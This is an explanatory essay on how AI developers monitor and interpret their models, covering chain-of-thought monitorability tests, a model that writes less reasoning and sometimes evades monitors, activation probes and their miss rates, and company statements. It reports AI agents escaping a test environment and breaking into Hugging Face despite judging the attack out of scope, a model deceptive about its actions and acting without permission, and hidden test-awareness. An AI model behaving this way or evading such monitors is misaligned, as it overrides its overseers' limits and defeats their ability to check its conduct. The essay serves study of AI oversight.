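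According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the joint paper's signatories asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI introduced such tests that December in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests come in three kinds:

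- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome: the researchers measure a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

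The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. The researchers run each test with a monitor given only the chain of thought, one given only actions and outputs, and one given both. OpenAI has since released datasets and code so that other developers can report the same scores.

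### GPT-6 Astra writes less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign of steganography and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

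Astra scored lower mainly because it writes shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap with Sol narrowed or closed on most tests. It remained on two, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion accompanied a health question. In both, the change researchers introduced had shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that change. The result with hints in 2025 was similar. However, Astra's final answers to the health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor given only the output did better with Astra, the newer model. OpenAI published the scores as charts, without the underlying figures.

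Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

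Astra's control over its reasoning changed even more abruptly. Earlier in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities instructed models to reason in certain ways, such as avoiding a relevant word or using only lowercase letters. Most models failed. GPT-5.2 identified its use of a forbidden word and then used the word four more times, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The Decoder reports a highest success rate of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports a highest rate of about 15.4%. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

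That reassurance ended within months, as newer models became better at controlling their reasoning. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Reinforcement learning had made models worse at this in the earlier study, but it made Astra better. OpenAI doesn't yet know why, though it is fairly confident that it didn't significantly grade Astra's reasoning during training.

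These results also complicate OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour. If it had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved even if Astra behaved no better. A difference in what the monitor caught can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in tests that depended on its actions. When researchers planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard cybersecurity tasks, Sol made a substantial attempt to use it 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI says its confidence in releasing Astra rests on its alignment results, so it matters how many of them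 depend on the monitor.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about Astra's alignment from low rates of misbehaviour. If a model wrote less of its reasoning, an evaluator might see the same good behaviour without finding out that the model suspected a test.

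### The dispute over looped layers

OpenAI was already answering questions about Astra's design the day before the model's release. *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, an exclusive in the technology publication The Information, had reported that OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, explains that the model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, so it can compute for longer before writing a token.

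Looping weakens the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text. If the 80-layer model from the earlier example runs all its layers twice, it can do 160 steps in each pass. It then needs 7 passes for the same 1,000-step task, so the minimum number of written tokens falls from 12 to 6. A looped model can also reason almost as well as a much deeper one while using less memory.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI disputes. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that the company disputes The Information's reporting and denies that Astra's thinking has moved into a hidden layer. OpenAI told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Kahn describes a narrower objection, in which Pachocki and his colleagues criticised the alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. According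 to Understanding AI, Pachocki also wrote that Astra's depth of computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

These statements are compatible if OpenAI looped some layers to save computing power and did not intend the shorter reasoning. But a factor of two isn't negligible, since in the example it halves the number of tokens the model has to write. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That leaves open whether those changes contributed to Astra's ability to do without written reasoning.

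Several critics were less worried about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. People inside OpenAI disagreed too. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers who said they had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they denied. In an open letter, they argued that companies shouldn't reduce monitorability further while still relying on it for safety.

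### Pachocki's forecast

Pachocki told reporters at the time of Astra's release that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. Three days later, in his essay, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes:

1. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
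2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better early training makes models more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

None of these depends on looping, and he had already said that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He thinks the problems may be solvable, but expects that AI progress will be increasingly limited by how much people can trust monitoring. He leads OpenAI's research, and his view fits the company's own measurements.

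Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten written reasoning, since it takes time and costs money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of Astra's successor, advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer than GPT-6 Astra on one internal test of professional work. Customers want this, but if the savings come from the chain of thought, monitors have less to read.

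In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to a passage of its system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released the model. Because OpenAI put no number on the limit, nobody outside the company can tell how close this change came to it.

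### What activations would have to supply

If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors can still check their actions. OpenAI found that actions alone would reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour, and in one sabotage test, a sensitive monitor with access to both actions and reasoning caught nearly all of the sabotage. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from actions because it can look like a lack of ability.

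An internal method would have to tell those two apart when the model has written nothing about its reasons. It would need to show what the model was trying to do, which takes more than a list of active concepts. It would also have to use little enough compute to run on very long transcripts, and stay accurate after the model is trained further.

No method described by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has yet met all these requirements in a published test. Linear probes take little compute, but each one detects only a property that somebody has already named. The Jacobian lens can show unspoken concepts but not how they relate. Natural-language autoencoders come closest to supplying the missing text, but their output can include fabrications, and Anthropic was not yet confident in its use of one to find unwritten reasoning in Claude Opus 4.8.

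OpenAI already uses activations in its monitoring. It describes a system that starts with activation classifiers, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains the later stages, in which other models read the reasoning and tool use and then investigate whole transcripts. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. In September it flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes. Both results are encouraging, but they reflect the whole system, including the models that read the chain of thought, so they don't show what the activation classifiers would have caught alone.

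OpenAI's monitorability tests could help answer that. Researchers could select attempts in which the model wrote almost nothing, give one monitor only the actions and another the actions plus the activations, and compare their scores. The activations would have to raise the score on cases such as deliberate underperformance, where a monitor can learn least from actions. In Astra's card, OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating.

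## How the developers' statements compare

AI developers often say that they don't fully understand their models, but they can mean different things by this. Sometimes they mean that they can't fully explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. At other times they mean that they can't foresee what the next model will be able to do, or how powerful AI will change society. Interpretability research deals directly only with the first of these, so a company could explain every step of a model's computation and still be wrong about the model's effect on jobs.

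### Mechanisms, abilities and consequences

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made remarks of all these kinds. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in May 2024, he said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability. That remark was about the mechanism, and a week later OpenAI published research that supported it, reporting how much of GPT-4's ability its sparse autoencoder failed to preserve.

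Altman's remarks of September 2026 were about the consequences of AI rather than how models work. On 1 September he wrote, "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote this in *Behind the Curtain*, which argues that the creators of AI can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. But someone could understand a model perfectly and still not understand its consequences. That week Altman also told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which Mills reports alongside his comment that models are becoming "superhuman" in some of their abilities.

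On 30 November, Altman wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He was warning about future systems and didn't say how well OpenAI understands its current ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote more bluntly in April 2025 that nobody could explain "at a specific or precise level" why a model summarising a document picks one word over another. This was slightly too strong even then, because Anthropic's researchers had just traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. But their tracing method worked on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so Amodei's remark was still true of most answers.

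Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that he expects further "transformative capabilities" as training improves, but "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He added that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

Google DeepMind's clearest statements come from its researchers. In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued in a personal capacity that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. In December 2025, the company's interpretability team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its guiding goal.

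Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, warned in a June 2026 editorial that AI may come to understand people better than people understand AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, wrote in November that "Safety and alignment is now the mission", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suleyman was announcing that Microsoft would publish measurements of its training progress, which is different from explaining its models.

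In a joint paper of July 2025 on reading a model's chain of thought, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also urged the same caution, warning that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). They were also unsure how often the models in their examples had written out their reasoning because the task required it, and how often they had only tended to do so. The difference matters because a model can lose a tendency during training and remain just as capable.

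### The same questions for each company

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it say it can't explain? | Why a model makes the choices it does (April 2025) | Its models' internal workings (May 2024); what future models will be able to do (November 2026) | A whole network, which its team no longer aims to reverse-engineer (December 2025) | How people can keep up with AI that learns about them faster than they learn about it (June 2026) |
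| Is there a number? | At least 65% of variance explained at one layer (May 2024); insight on about a quarter of prompts (March 2025) | Reconstruction worth 10% of GPT-4's training compute (June 2024) | Probes scored up to 0.048 lower on an autoencoder's output (March 2025) | None for understanding |
| Where does it say so? | Chief executive's essay, papers, system cards | Executives' remarks, a paper, system cards | Researchers' posts | Editorial by an executive |
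| Does internal analysis bear on releases? | It is part of the audits, but the findings didn't stop the release of Opus 4.6 or 4.8 (2026) | Activation classifiers help monitor models (2026); their weight in release decisions is unknown | Unknown; probes monitor Gemini for misuse after release (January 2026) | Unknown |
| What does it predict? | Reliable diagnosis of problems within 5 to 10 years (April 2025) | Alignment auditing will get worse (November 2026) | More progress from methods tested on practical tasks (December 2025) | Understanding may become harder (June 2026) |

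"Unknown" means that evidence is missing. The table leaves out Meta, xAI and the developers in China and Europe, but they may have published on the subject or have a view. A company's silence about the limits of its understanding doesn't show how well it understands its models.

Most of the numbers come from research papers, and executives seldom give any when they talk about understanding models. Amodei is an exception. He compared the number of features Anthropic had found with the number he thought a small model might contain.

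The companies' figures measure different things, so readers can't use them to judge which company understands its models best. Anthropic's 65% is a share of variance, OpenAI's 10% is a share of computing power, and Google DeepMind's 0.048 is a fall in a detector's score. A company that measures and publishes its failures also looks worse than one that does neither. A shared standard could help. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. If its members all reported how much computing power their interpretability tools lose, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, people could compare the figures for the first time.

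### An MRI and a microscope

Amodei's best-known metaphor for interpretability is an MRI scan. He used it mainly for a tool he hoped would exist within 5 to 10 years, so Anthropic's papers don't contradict him when they report how much today's tools miss. But he also used it in the present tense, writing that "the MRI of interpretability" can help researchers refine their interventions. He added that recent results had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

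The comparison to a medical scan is misleading as a description of existing tools. A clean scan helps doctors rule things out because the machine images the whole organ and they know what a healthy one looks like. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic warned, a month before Amodei's essay, that a search of their graphs that finds nothing would be very weak evidence of safety. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in 2026, reads a part of the activations that accounts for less than a tenth of their variance. There is also no reference model known to be healthy throughout.

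Google DeepMind used a more modest image when it released the Gemma Scope 2 tools in December 2025. VandeHei and Allen quote the company calling them "a microscope" that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about". A microscope shows a small area in detail, rather than giving a patient a general check-up, and sometimes reveals something unexpected. This is roughly what sparse autoencoders have done best, as when OpenAI's researchers came across the "toxic persona".

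The microscope comparison also fails because an autoencoder, unlike a microscope, shows a reconstruction of the specimen rather than the specimen itself. In its own experiment, Google DeepMind found that the reconstruction had lost information that a probe needed to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. The company also said it wanted the tools to help find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". That is a reasonable aim, but a researcher who finds such a discrepancy has to check that it comes from the model and not from the reconstruction.

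OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", while its safety overview for the same model reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Both statements can be true, but the difficulty of monitoring Astra is a reason to be less certain that it is the most aligned model. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful attacks in simulated tests contained no written reasoning, only tool calls.

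### Anthropic's roadmap and the 2027 goal

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals and records their outcomes. As of 19 October 2026, the roadmap does not mention Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

From February to October, the roadmap did include a smaller commitment on interpretability, under a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic keeps the text of the goal in *Previous goals*. The company would assess its models before release and aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The deadline was 1 October 2026.

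Anthropic's smaller goal is far easier to achieve than the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. An interpretability tool would arguably provide a meaningful signal if it revealed one important problem that behavioural tests had missed. The 2027 goal would require tools to reliably find more than half of all problems, including kinds that nobody had thought of. Even for the smaller goal, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in achieving the interpretability parts, compared with "high confidence" in the rest of the assessment. It warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

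Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. This shows that Anthropic uses interpretability, but the company didn't say whether the results had added the meaningful signal it was aiming for.

Anthropic could have argued that its interpretability methods had succeeded. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with misuse more often when researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, and that Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about graders without writing that reasoning down. Behavioural tests alone had not shown either. Both findings came with serious doubts about the method, which may be why Anthropic didn't cite them as proof of success.

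On some other parts of the goal, the company openly acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also said it had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

Another entry from the same day concerns a measurable goal, with a clear standard for failure. Anthropic had promised to build an internal automated system that was at least as good at getting past its biological-weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It made 24 comparisons between the two, covering 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards. The automated system did better in 23 and tied in one, and it took 24 to 48 hours where the outsiders had taken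 weeks or months.

Anthropic could set a similar test for interpretability by having two teams audit the same models for the same length of time, one with access to activations and one without, and counting the confirmed problems each team found. AuditBench already does something like this with planted flaws. For new commercial models, the count would be smaller and harder to confirm, but it would address the question the October update left open.

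Anthropic has not replaced the retired goal. It says it is considering which goals are most effective for alignment and will publish more about its thinking. The roadmap now has five dated goals, two of them on policy and none specifically on alignment. One of the five is an "eyes on everything" state for AI development inside the company, in which AI would analyse central records of what people and models do. That could catch a misbehaving model without anyone having to explain its computation.

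In the roadmap, Anthropic also commits to trying to avoid weakening its goals because "we simply can't execute". The company didn't give that as its reason here, and the update contains too little detail for an outsider to judge whether it applied. The update does suggest that the 2027 goal is far from being met, since a company whose tools could reliably detect most problems could presumably have said easily that they added something to behavioural tests. On 1 September, according to VandeHei and Allen, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditors would need "new techniques (e.g. interpretability-based) if we want to keep up".

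Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in areas such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by then. In 2025, Amodei thought scans of a model's internals would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models. Such analysis is now part of the testing, but its influence on whether a model is released has been much less visible.

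### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power expect engineers to provide one. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases about reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover the deployment of finished models.

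OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or power stations, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a fairly direct admission of limited understanding. An aircraft engineer can argue from the design of each part, but nobody designed the parts of a neural network, and it can develop abilities its developers didn't plan.

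The guidelines try to make training safe without requiring an explanation of how the model works. As The Indian Express describes them, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes, and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. They should test their sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) by having models try to break out, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which training can't continue. Tools that read activations might help with this tracking.

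By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of the processes it had introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also checks monitorability during training and before deployment. Because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", it depends heavily on sandboxes during research and trains its frontier models without access to the live internet.

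Sandboxing is a sensible way to handle a system that nobody fully understands, since a good sandbox can contain a model whatever its motives. It helps less after release, when people want the model to use their files, accounts and computers. OpenAI accepts this and says it relies more on alignment once a model has broader access. A safety case for a released model therefore needs stronger evidence about what the model will do, and better interpretability would be most useful in providing that evidence.

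OpenAI acted on evidence about behaviour in its most public decision against a release, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (thezvi reproduces her explanation). Ordinary tests were enough to stop the release, which is some evidence against the view that developers can learn little about deception without looking inside a model. But the case doesn't show whether the tests missed other deception.

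### How OpenAI uses activations

In August, OpenAI described a system for monitoring models as they work. Classifiers inspect the activations at every token a model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power required by the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

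On 29 October, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gave a more detailed description. The classifiers, also called activation probes, form the first of four layers. OpenAI sets them to flag as many possible problems as they can, even if some are false alarms. A language model then reviews what they flag.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared for further review. This lets it estimate how much they miss. Suppose the probes clear 2 million pieces of activity, and reviewers find 4 real problems among the 100,000 in the sample. The probes have then probably missed about 80 in all. The estimate is poor when problems are rare, because each one has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one of k missed problems is

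1 − 0.95^k

With 14 missed problems, this is about 51%, and it passes 95% only with 59 missed problems. Even then, the reviewer has to recognise the problem. OpenAI could publish the miss rate it estimates in this way, which would give outsiders a measure of how well its internal analysis works in everyday use.

OpenAI sends its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic straight to a language model that reads the reasoning and actions, without first using probes to decide what deserves attention. The probes therefore mostly save computing power, which lets OpenAI monitor more activity than it otherwise could, but for the activity that worries it most, it relies on text and actions.

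The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face shows why it prefers text. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent as writing that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing it and they should continue. A probe might have raised an alarm, but it couldn't have supplied that explanation. However, there was too much text for people to read, so the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

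In November, OpenAI president Greg Brockman joined Pachocki in warning that this source of explanations may get worse, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### A limit that depends on understanding

Pachocki's essay of 22 November contains the most specific proposal from any developer for linking AI progress to understanding of AI. He wants companies to agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not to exceed it until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

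To measure capability, he proposes perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)) / N

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 0. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

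If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of about 37%, 40% and 47%, with the next stage at about 50%. The steps look small, and as Pachocki himself says, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI can therefore measure very precisely how well its models predict text, but it cannot say what a slightly better model will do.

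Perplexity has other weaknesses as a measure, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Writing out a chain of thought makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, though Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

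The larger gap in the proposal is that OpenAI gives a number for capability but none for understanding. A "successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring could catch 60% of sabotage or 99.9%, and the company hasn't said which would be enough to let development continue. The limit it promised in Astra's system card had no figure either.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November, writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They also wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

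### Who gains from admitting ignorance

Companies can benefit from saying that they don't understand their products. Such statements make the products sound powerful and support calls for rules that may suit the company. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose what they find. Such rules would cost a large company proportionately less than a small one. Anthropic also hopes to sell interpretability to customers who need decisions explained, so it benefits if people believe both that models are opaque and that Anthropic is making them less so.

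Amodei published his own proposals for a law on the same day as the OpenAI essay. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The wait could help with a problem Anthropic has described, which is that its interpretability work on a new model may take longer than the time before release. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two companies is that OpenAI's essay would leave decisions to an agreement among developers, while Amodei's would leave them to the law.

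OpenAI has sometimes called for government involvement. In September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A company that has slowed down has an obvious interest in rules that slow its competitors too. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

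The developers' statements may still be true, and they deserve more weight when they go against the company's interests. Pachocki had called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet, so he gained little commercially by announcing that it was getting weaker. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that a method they had spent much of a year on did worse than a simple probe. Anthropic gave better evidence of concern than an essay when, according to Diario TI, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

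Microsoft had less to lose by supporting the sharing of perplexity scores. Suleyman reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission, and noted that this was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The disclosure is useful because the two companies' scores are directly comparable, but it also lets Microsoft tell customers that its model is nearly as good as one of OpenAI's.

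Statements to investors can differ from statements to the public. In a September essay, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier AI development. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, Anthropic wrote that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by thezvi. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so companies word these documents carefully and avoid unnecessary promises. The sentence means that readers should not have taken Amodei's essay as a commitment about Claude's release dates. It doesn't prove that he was insincere, and Anthropic later delayed a training run.

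The same legal risk may explain why Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has not disclosed perplexity scores. The quiet period after its share sale lasts until 14 December 2026. If it published an important number now, investors could ask why the S-1 had omitted it. Amodei still published a policy proposal on 30 November, but a measurement of the company's models is riskier to release than an argument about legislation. Anthropic's silence on perplexity is therefore poor evidence of what its scores are or whether it considers perplexity a good measure.
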